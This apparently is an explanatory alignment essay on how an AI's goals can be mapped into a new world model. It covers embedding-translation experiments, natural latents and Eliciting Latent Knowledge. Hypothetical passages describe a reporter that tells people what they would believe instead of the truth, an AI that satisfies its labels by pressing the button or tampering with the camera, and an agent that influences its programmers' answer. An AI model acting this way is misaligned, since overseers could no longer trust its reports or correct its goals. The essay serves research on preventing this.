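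2 Σₖ (Xₐₖ − X_bₖ)(Yₐₖ − Y_bₖ),

where k runs over all the other concepts. The distance between a and b drops out, because it is the same after the exchange. If the sum is negative, the wrong pairing has the better score.

For example, let a be diamond, b moissanite, and the only other concept a ring. In the vision model, the ring is 0.5 from diamond and 0.4 from moissanite, perhaps because the photographs include rough diamonds. In the language model, it is 0.4 from diamond and 0.6 from moissanite, because people write about diamond rings more often. The true pairing has a total squared difference of (0.5 − 0.4)² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.05. The exchanged pairing has a total of (0.5 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0.01, so the program chooses it over the true one.

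Matching methods most easily swap concepts that are close together. The distances from a and b to any third concept can't differ by more than the distance between a and b. With N concepts, swapping a and b therefore changes the matching objective by at most 2(N − 2)XₐbYₐb. If both models put a and b half as far apart, this limit falls to a quarter, and a small disagreement about the other concepts is enough to swap a and b. Matching methods usually don't mistake trucks for diamonds, since both models put them far apart and mostly agree about what else is near each.

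Søgaard and colleagues broke down their results by word type, which is the closest these experiments come to an error analysis. From English to Spanish, the method translated 86% of adjectives correctly, 81% of nouns and 66% of verbs. It translated only 46% of words with the same spelling and meaning in both languages, which they attribute to loan words and proper names. A likely reason is that a surname's nearest neighbours are other surnames, used in much the same way. If so, names of particular people would be among the riskiest things to translate by structure alone, which would be a problem for an agent whose goal mentions Ruth.

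### Translating whole sentences

The best results come from pairs of models that both process text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates the embeddings of whole passages between models. It learned from a different set of a million passages for each model, all drawn from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers.

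Like Conneau's method, vec2vec trains one network to translate and others to detect translations. It adds the requirements that translating an embedding and then translating it back should approximately recover the original, and that translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings. In an experiment with one pair of models, removing either requirement reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

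To test their translation method, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage from one text model to another and looked for the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the second model. Across twenty combinations of five models, the closest one belonged to the same passage between 82% and 100% of the time. But training was unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80%, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair, so the team trained several versions and kept the best.

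Judging by a simpler method that Dar (2025) tested in *mini-vec2vec* on the same models and source of text, many of the remaining mistakes were search errors. The method sorts each model's embeddings into 20 groups, then pairs the groups' centres across models by comparing how similar the centres are to one another within each model, much as Schnaus's team paired categories. It repeats this 30 times, then describes every passage by its similarity to the paired centres and uses these descriptions to find rough matches. Finally, it fits a rotation or reflection to those matches and refines the result.

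Dar's method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes between one and seven days on a graphics processor. It was right at least 96% of the time for every combination. For the combination where vec2vec did worst, accuracy rose from 82% to 96%. The embeddings were the same kind as before, so they already contained the structure needed for a good match. In the rare cases when Dar's method failed, it still got about 90% right.

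The results were less reassuring when Jha and colleagues took the translators trained on Wikipedia answers and tested them on medical records, which were unlike their training data. The table shows the results for one translator, which translates from a model called Granite to one called GTE.

| | Wikipedia answers | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between translation and correct embedding | 0.87 | 0.85 |
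| Closest embedding is the correct one | 95% | 8% |

The average similarity hardly changed, but the translator now nearly always picked the wrong record. Medical records presumably resemble one another so much that a translation can be close to the right one and even closer to many others. A competing method scored even higher on similarity, at 0.92, but ranked the candidates little better than random.

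Choosing the wrong record would matter less if it described a patient with the same illness. To check what the translations preserved, the team compared each one with 2,673 disease descriptions and looked at the ten closest. At least one of the ten applied to the patient for 36% of the translated records, compared with 100% for GTE's own embeddings. So the translation had lost much of the information a doctor would care about.

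Some other pairs of models did far better. Translation between GTE and a related model, Stella, was right for every medical record, but translation from GTR to E5 found the correct record 1% of the time. Translation from text models to CLIP, which was trained partly on pictures, was right between 0% and 35% of the time even on Wikipedia answers.

### How much do different models agree?

These failures might be temporary if all capable models were converging on one picture of the world. Two papers from 2026 found that the evidence for such convergence depends on what one measures.

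Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can look more alike by chance. Embeddings with more numbers in them give higher scores on many measures of similarity, even when they are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled which picture belonged to which text, recalculated the best result many times, and found a threshold τ that shuffled data seldom exceed. The calibrated score is

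(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, and it is zero if s is below τ. An original score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.25, and zero if the threshold is 0.40. The precaution is similar to testing a search on a network with random weights.

After calibration, the convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

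*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on numerical relations such as distances. The paper adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' networks share.

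On 204 pairs of vision and language models, this measure showed the same trend as the neighbour measure and correlated with it at 0.968. The team then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link to about 39% of its full weight, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score. It is more informative that the tendency of larger models to agree better also weakened as the requirement for matching lengths became stricter. So the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but it is mostly about which things are related and much less about exact distances.

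This may help to explain the scoring errors in blind matching, since the scoring formula compares exact distances. But when Schnaus and colleagues matched neighbours instead, using DINOv2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 79% to 70% on CINIC-10. This is a small test, because lists of neighbours contain little information when there are only ten categories.

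Matching by neighbours can't tell diamond from moissanite if both have the same neighbours and appear in the same lists, because swapping them leaves every list unchanged, as with the diamond and the glass in the sealed box. Both 2026 papers also measured agreement between items that the researchers had already paired correctly. That agreement can be well above chance even when a wrong pairing would score higher.

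### When an agent acts on the match

No system in these experiments went on to pursue the concept it had matched. The accuracy figures are averages over many concepts or passages, while an agent may care about only one. If a method pairs eight of ten categories correctly but swaps diamond and glass, its accuracy is 80%, yet an agent that values only diamond would pursue glass instead.

An agent that maximised a translated value would also make rare errors common, as with silicon. Suppose a translated concept of diamond is accurate except for one object in 10,000, which gets a higher score than any real diamond. A test on 1,000 random objects has about a 90% chance of missing all these exceptions. An agent that considers 100,000 random designs and builds the one with the highest score will almost certainly build an exception.

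Maximising makes other errors smaller, as with butyl rubber, so the figures aren't a lower limit on the damage either. A more relevant experiment would use a program to search for pictures or texts that score as highly as possible on a translated concept, then ask people whether the results are examples of the original concept.

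## What distinguishes a faithful mapping from a convenient one?

One could test a mapping by maximising the translated concept and having people judge the results, but an agent with a new ontology may produce results that nobody can judge. Designers therefore want tests that distinguish a faithful mapping from a convenient one without requiring the right answer in advance. People have proposed several, and each catches some convenient mappings but misses others.

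### Tests on the mapping itself

One test is whether any rival mapping scores as well. This test reveals the problem with the sealed box, because a thorough search would find that swapping the diamond and the glass leaves the score unchanged. It is best to compare the utilities that two mappings produce, since a rival that only swaps two equally valued states does no harm. Zheng (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proves that varied data can rule out rivals. If the classes in the data are diverse enough, a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind them, and with partial diversity it can still identify some. The jeweller's stock lacked this diversity, since every diamond in the shop had all five features.

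But a mapping can be wrong even when no other mapping scores as well. When Schnaus and colleagues checked every possible way to pair ten categories, the best-scoring pairing for two of their models got only one category in ten right.

Simplicity is another candidate. It counts against a mapping that works as a look-up table, like the unrestricted maps that fit an algorithm to a random network, because such a mapping has to list its cases one by one. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a situation where simplicity favours the wrong mapping, even though the faithful one is short. A machine guards a diamond in a vault. The owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the machine's model records what is at every point in space. The faithful mapping only has to find the diamond's position and check which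 of the three places includes it.

The definition of a diamond gets longer as the machine models the world in finer detail, as molecules, then atoms, then fields. A mapping that reads "diamond" off the picture from the vault's camera stays the same length, so in a detailed enough model it is shorter than the mapping that identifies the actual diamond. A strong demand for simplicity could therefore rule out the correct translation, as a participant in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out.

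Translating concepts from the old ontology into the new one and back shows whether the mapping loses a distinction. If it turns both "diamond" and "moissanite" into "clear hard stone", no return translation can separate them again. The test has to start from the old ontology because a round trip from a more detailed one always loses something, as in the five-cell corridor.

*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) sets conditions for an ideal translation between two agents who are aware of different possibilities. One is that translation preserves negation as far as their awareness allows. If both recognise the same possibilities, the translation of "not a diamond" must be the negation of the translation of "a diamond". The paper proves that its conditions hold exactly when there is a joint set of states that each agent's language describes incompletely. But there can be more than one such set.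 The sealed box has two, one for each way of matching its contents, and both give translations that preserve every negation and return every statement unchanged when it is translated there and back.

New cases are a harder test of a mapping. For example, one map aligned an algorithm with an untrained language model but failed on unfamiliar names. However, someone has to choose cases that would reveal a bad mapping and know the right answers to them.

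In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong treats a move to slightly different surroundings and a change in the laws of physics as points on one continuum. If he is right, designers could test an agent on an ontological crisis that they already understand. They could train it on the physics of 1900, introduce quantum mechanics, and check whether it can still identify diamond. Success would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence of how the agent would handle physics that the designers don't understand either.

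In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky suggests a test for people, which is to ask what someone would value if they had grown up knowing the new theory and no one had suggested it was upsetting. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. A child who had always known this would probably still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter, so by this test it would be wrong to conclude that warmth was an illusion. Consistency alone couldn't rule out that conclusion, because an agent that stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one that comes to value the motion.

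The test gives no clear answer if the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, thinking it was the same thing as the heat of a fireplace. A child who had always known the difference might value both or only the fireplace's heat.

### Natural latents

These tests all start from an existing mapping. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead look for concepts that are certain to have a translation in any new ontology an agent adopts from a broad class.

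Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these observations with hidden variables, called latents, and the two sets of latents may have nothing obvious in common. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be detailed measurements of the two halves of a broken stone, and Alice's latent could be the material. Two conditions matter:

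- **Mediation.** The latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to determine the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The stone's material nearly meets them, because either half reveals it, and the scratches and vibrations of one half are mostly unrelated to those of the other.

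By the main theorem, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy, both always equal Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they never vary, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

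Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, because the agents use them to explain how the two parts are connected. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it must therefore be a function of Bob's, even if she knows nothing about how Bob thinks.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

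Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for error, and illustrate it with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority.

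On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. This figure makes sense. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, and Carol gives that a probability of about 0.06. The theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority result to within

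0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The batches have to be large for this to work. If each batch were a single flip, knowing the second would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the first. The bound would then be 1.84 bits, which is useless because a result with two possible values can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with very many atoms gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks far enough apart are otherwise almost unrelated. So if the thermostat's new physics explains how the chunks are connected, the agent can calculate the temperature from it, whether or not it contains atoms.

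The same reasoning applies across time when part of a system's state lasts and the rest gets scrambled. A stone's material connects it today with the stone next year, while its vibrations next year will have practically nothing to do with today's.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. But an agent often changes its ontology because its old predictions failed, and then the guarantee holds only for the parts of the world that the old theory got right. The two successors of Newtonian mass are nearly equal in those parts, so the theorem, like Rivat's proposal about old terms, doesn't determine which one Newtonian mass should map to.

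Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from each part and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Suppose X₁ is everything about Ruth on Monday and X₂ is everything about her on Tuesday. Either day is enough to identify her as Ruth. But a bad mood on Monday makes a bad mood on Tuesday more likely without making it certain, so a latent that explains the connection must contain something about Monday that can't be learned from Tuesday alone. The guarantee still covers the fact that this is Ruth, but not everything that connects her days, which is closer to what Parfit thought mattered.

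The sealed box has no useful natural latent either, since no observation distinguishes the diamond from the glass. The theory gives no guarantee in this case, which is better than choosing a mapping arbitrarily, as de Blanc's search does.

A more serious limit is that stand-ins can be redundant too. If a stone breaks in two, you can learn its colour, its density and whether a thermal probe would identify it as diamond from either half, so all three properties have guaranteed translations. If an agent's word "diamond" meant "makes the probe read diamond", the agent could translate the concept perfectly and go on collecting moissanite. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have the hard task of finding out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

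The translation that the theorem guarantees can also be hard to find. If Bob's latent is the raw measurements X₁, a program translating Alice's concept into his terms would have to find a function that recognises the material from those measurements.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach from a single latent to a whole system of concepts. *Condensation* explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The best library minimizes the amount of text the clerks fetch. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations belong in their own notebook, because otherwise a clerk answering questions about both subjects would fetch the same material twice.

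Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data nearly as well as possible have approximately equivalent latents, so they can translate between their schemes. "Diamond" could then be a separate concept below "crystal", with its own translation. The guarantee for each latent is weaker than for a natural latent. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, each of one person's latents is a function of the matching latent in the other scheme and the more general ones above it. In an ideal scheme, any single observation must also determine every latent that contributes to it. Data in distinct clusters come close to this, since a single point shows roughly where its cluster's centre is.

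The theory applies only after someone has chosen the questions. *Condensation* points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. If visitors ask only whether a stone is clear and whether it scratches sapphire, the best library doesn't need to separate moissanite from diamond.

### Pointing at the thing

Labelled examples can settle what these theories leave open. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. A few labels can then narrow the candidates to one. Even a crude clue can help a lot, as identical spellings did for programs that match words between languages.

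A label is connected to the world only through a chain of causes, and the agent has to work out which link in the chain the label refers to. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* uses the example of teaching an AI about strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means that a strawberry caused the pixels. A photograph of a strawberry would satisfy a goal about the pixels themselves, which is the same weakness as in a thermostat's goal about its thermometer reading.

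A mapping that picks a cause of the pixels instead of the pixels themselves can still pick the wrong cause, because there are many. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines one person putting objects on a pedestal while another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The causal chain runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to what the second person sees and believes, and finally to the button. The AI could take any of these links as its goal. A plastic strawberry would satisfy a goal about the second person's belief, and a small robot that ran over and pressed the button would satisfy a goal about the button.

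The later links also fit the labels better. Suppose the second person labels 1,000 objects and makes five mistakes, one of them by accidentally pressing the button for a scarf. The concept "strawberry" agrees with 995 of the labels, while "whatever gets the button pressed" agrees with all 1,000. An AI might understand strawberries long before it understands people, so it could start with the right concept and later replace it with a wrong one that fits the labels better.

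Experiments don't help, because the AI gets their results from the button. If it tests a plastic strawberry that fools the person, the button still registers a strawberry. Yudkowsky therefore prefers that the AI describe the possible goals to people and ask which they meant. He also suggests stopping the concept from getting more complicated once the AI has learned it well enough. Otherwise the AI might keep adding obscure properties of the fruit that amount to a model of what fools the person. A very cautious AI could also stay close to the labelled examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

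There is a similar doubt about the links in the causal chain before the person's judgement. The diamond caused the label, but so did the light coming off it. A designer could separate the two by taking redundant measurements with different instruments. A camera and a scale both respond to the stone, but only the camera responds to the light, so a variable that can be inferred from either instrument's readings is more likely to represent the stone.

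Even then, the instruments may not show where the labelled thing ends. A camera and a scale would respond to the gold setting as well as the stone. *Labeling the world* (Zwicky, 2018) makes this point about painted labels and the arrows in visual dictionaries, which don't show how much of an object they name. People use rules of thumb about what the labeller probably meant, and an agent would need something similar.

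Arbital also describes a problem, raised by Christiano, for an AI advanced enough to model distant superintelligences. If such a superintelligence predictably ran many simulations of AIs in the same position, it could choose what the most probable cause of the AI's sensory data would be.

### Keeping the old way of recognising it

An agent has some procedure for recognising what it values, and it could keep using that procedure to locate those things in a new ontology. Dai's robot, for example, collected coins until someone replaced its model with particle physics. Its old procedure classified camera images as "coin" or "not a coin". The new model can represent the light, the camera and the procedure as arrangements of particles. The robot could therefore calculate how its old procedure would have classified any arrangement on the floor, and find its coins without a definition of a coin in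 terms of particles.

The re-described procedure keeps its old weaknesses. If the agent mistook moissanite for diamond before the change, it still does. The procedure also gives no good answer for cases the old ontology excluded. For example, someone who believes the mind is an indivisible soul has no rule for brain damage, and someone who thinks teleporting a person differs from printing a copy from a destructive scan may discover that the two are the same process in physics.

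It seems better to use the recognition procedure only to collect samples. The agent could gather the stones that the procedure accepted in ordinary conditions, then look in the new ontology for what they share and why the procedure accepted them. For the jeweller's diamonds, the carbon lattice explains the hardness, the transparency and the thermal reading. Moissanite found later would then not count as diamond, even though the old procedure accepts it.

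This works if most of the samples were genuine. If half of the "diamonds" in the shop had been moissanite, the samples would not share a single material. The agent would then be unable to determine from the samples whether the word had meant one material or both, and would have to decide some other way.

### Translating knowledge or predicting belief

The vault example makes the difference between a faithful mapping and a convenient one precise. In the full version, a learned model called the predictor takes past camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show. The machine carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account to predict the footage.

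Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second part, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the variables people use, such as the diamond's location, and answers from those.
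- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still in place. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. If the people who labelled the training cases made mistakes, the human simulator would fit those cases better because it reproduces the mistakes. For the same reason, the button in Yudkowsky's example would fit its training cases better than the strawberry would.

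The training answers can't separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalising features of the reporter itself. They assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities, and looked for a counterexample to each proposal.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
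|---|---|---|
| A long description | The translator needs only a definition for each concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. | In a huge predictor, the definitions may be longer than the model of human reasoning. |
| Long computation | The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. | If human inferences are easy to simulate, their cost stays fixed while the cost of translation grows with the predictor. |
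| Reliance on the last steps of the prediction | The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can finish the footage. | If a thief rigs the camera first, the predictor may establish what people will believe before it establishes whether the theft happens. |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the exact variables of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the footage. | The simulator can store a description of the intended predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. |
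| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator reports tampering when it is visible but not in a nearly identical case when it is hidden. | The simulator can work out which answers will look consistent to people. |

These counterexamples show that no penalty in the table is guaranteed to work, but not that training would usually produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately considered worst cases, and thought that combining speed and consistency might still succeed. For example, the speed penalty fails only if the training questions are easy enough for a simulated person to answer quickly.

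Christiano and colleagues also considered whether people could simply see that a mapping was right. If aliens simulating our universe gave us the program and a way to watch ourselves in it, the match between the program and everyday objects might "click into place" once we found it. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, someone similarly observed that people in ordinary conversation can often tell after very few examples that another person has got a concept. This is plausible for concepts people share, but Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this answer because they wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, however unfamiliar.

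### Is this a problem only for hard-coded goals?

Christiano had earlier doubted that the problem was real. In the comments on Arbital, he argued that it arises from writing a goal directly in terms of one model of the world, which everyone agrees is a bad way to build an AI. A realistic AI would learn what "programmer" or "diamond" means from its perceptions. When its theory of physics changed, it could use the same method to learn what the word means under the new theory. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs, and would even help it choose the new theory. He said that Nick Bostrom had independently given much the same response.

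The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, and it fits how people handle new theories. Chemists didn't lose track of diamonds when they learned about nuclei, because diamonds were among the things the new theory had to explain. An agent that learns this way gets its mapping from the evidence, as in Colthurst's objection to de Blanc, and never has to compare two finished models.

But the objection assumes that the agent learned the right concept. If it learned "whatever people call a diamond", that concept would also update smoothly with its beliefs, and a better understanding of people would only make it better at finding things that fool them. The vault example shows how this could happen without a hard-coded goal, since people train the reporter on examples. Christiano's later work with Cotra and Xu thus answers his own objection, and it treats ontology identification as a crucial part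 of the problem.

The agent's new model may also contain nothing that corresponds to the old concept. Christiano and colleagues considered searching for the most accurate model that people can still use, hoping it would add to human concepts without replacing them. They found that in the worst case the best model could discard familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber". People could then use it to predict the camera footage but not to answer questions about the diamond.

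Christiano and colleagues worried most about a model whose internal concepts are so messy that people couldn't even describe them as more or less detailed than their own. They thought this was a more likely source of trouble than a dramatic change in physics, but were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty it accounted for, and mentioned both 50% and 5% as possible figures.

Christiano has also described a version of the problem that involves translation instead of physics. Suppose a language model learns English and Klingon from separate texts and becomes fluent in both, but there are no translated texts and nobody speaks both languages. The model seems to have what it needs to translate, but it is unclear how to train it to do so. People can't rate its translations, because they don't know any Klingon. If one copy of the model translates "qapla" as "great success" and another translates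 it as "minor success", the evidence for which is right is scattered across many phrases, which people can't interpret without translating other words.

His tentative idea was to train a helper that explains Klingon phrases in English, and to judge it by how well a person who reads the explanations can predict the next Klingon word. A commenter pointed out that if the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can say the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person will then predict the right word even if the text was about something else. The matching methods for word embeddings avoid this problem because they don't use explanations, but they give the reader no way to find out what an untranslatable word means or how confident the model is.

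### When several mappings pass

Sometimes more than one mapping will pass the tests. Armstrong told AXRP that some concepts have one clear extrapolation, some have several, and some are a mixture. The agent then needs a rule for how to act while it is unresolved which mapping to use.

Suppose two mappings for "diamond" remain. One counts only carbon in the diamond lattice, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.9. The other also counts silicon crystals and has a probability of 0.1. The agent has three options, and each mapping measures utility in tonnes of what it counts as diamond.

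| Option | Utility if only carbon counts | Utility if silicon also counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make 100 tonnes of diamond | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make 2,000 tonnes of silicon crystals | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |

An agent that averages over the mappings makes silicon, although it is 90% sure that silicon is worthless. As with the emulations of Ruth, an unlikely mapping determines the decision because utility is easy to produce under that mapping.

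The cautious policy for Newtonian mass, acting only where the mappings agree, would have the agent make diamond here, since both mappings rank it above doing nothing. But the policy depends heavily on which mappings are on the list. If they all count moissanite as diamond, the agent will make moissanite without finding any disagreement. If the list is very long, as it would be with unrestricted maps, some mapping will rank almost any plan below doing nothing, and the agent may never act.

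Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers, especially when the remaining mappings lead to different plans. In the example, an agent that learned the answer first would get 100 if only carbon counts and 2,000 if silicon counts too, for an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 290. This is 90 more than the best average without asking, so even an agent that averages over the mappings should ask if it would lose less than 90 by doing so.

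The same numbers give the agent a reason to influence the reply, since it can get 2,000 after one answer and only 100 after the other. To prevent this, Arbital suggests that the agent treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact about what the programmers meant when they built the agent. Persuading them to say "silicon" wouldn't change what they had meant, so the agent would only get a false answer.

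The programmers also have to understand the question. They can say whether silicon counts, but if the two mappings differ only in how they treat some pattern in a field that no human theory describes, the agent has to explain the difference in human terms. That explanation is also a translation, and it could be wrong in the same way as the mappings.

The agent also can't consult its programmers until it has found them in its new ontology. Arbital suggests looking for the agents that caused the AI's code. This description doesn't mention carbon atoms, so it might still work after the agent's model of physics changes, but it could also fit the programmers' employer, or another program that wrote part of the code. The designers could instead specify a channel, such as a particular keyboard, and have the agent accept whatever arrives through it. The agent would then obey anyone who used the keyboard,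 and it might press the keys itself if that were easier.

Asking the programmers early would probably help. While the old ontology still works, they could identify themselves in both models and check that the agent had matched them correctly. If the agent waits until it has discarded the old model, it may need one of the doubtful mappings to find someone to ask. An agent that looked for the nearest match might choose its own simulation of the programmers, which would answer promptly and in the words they usually use.
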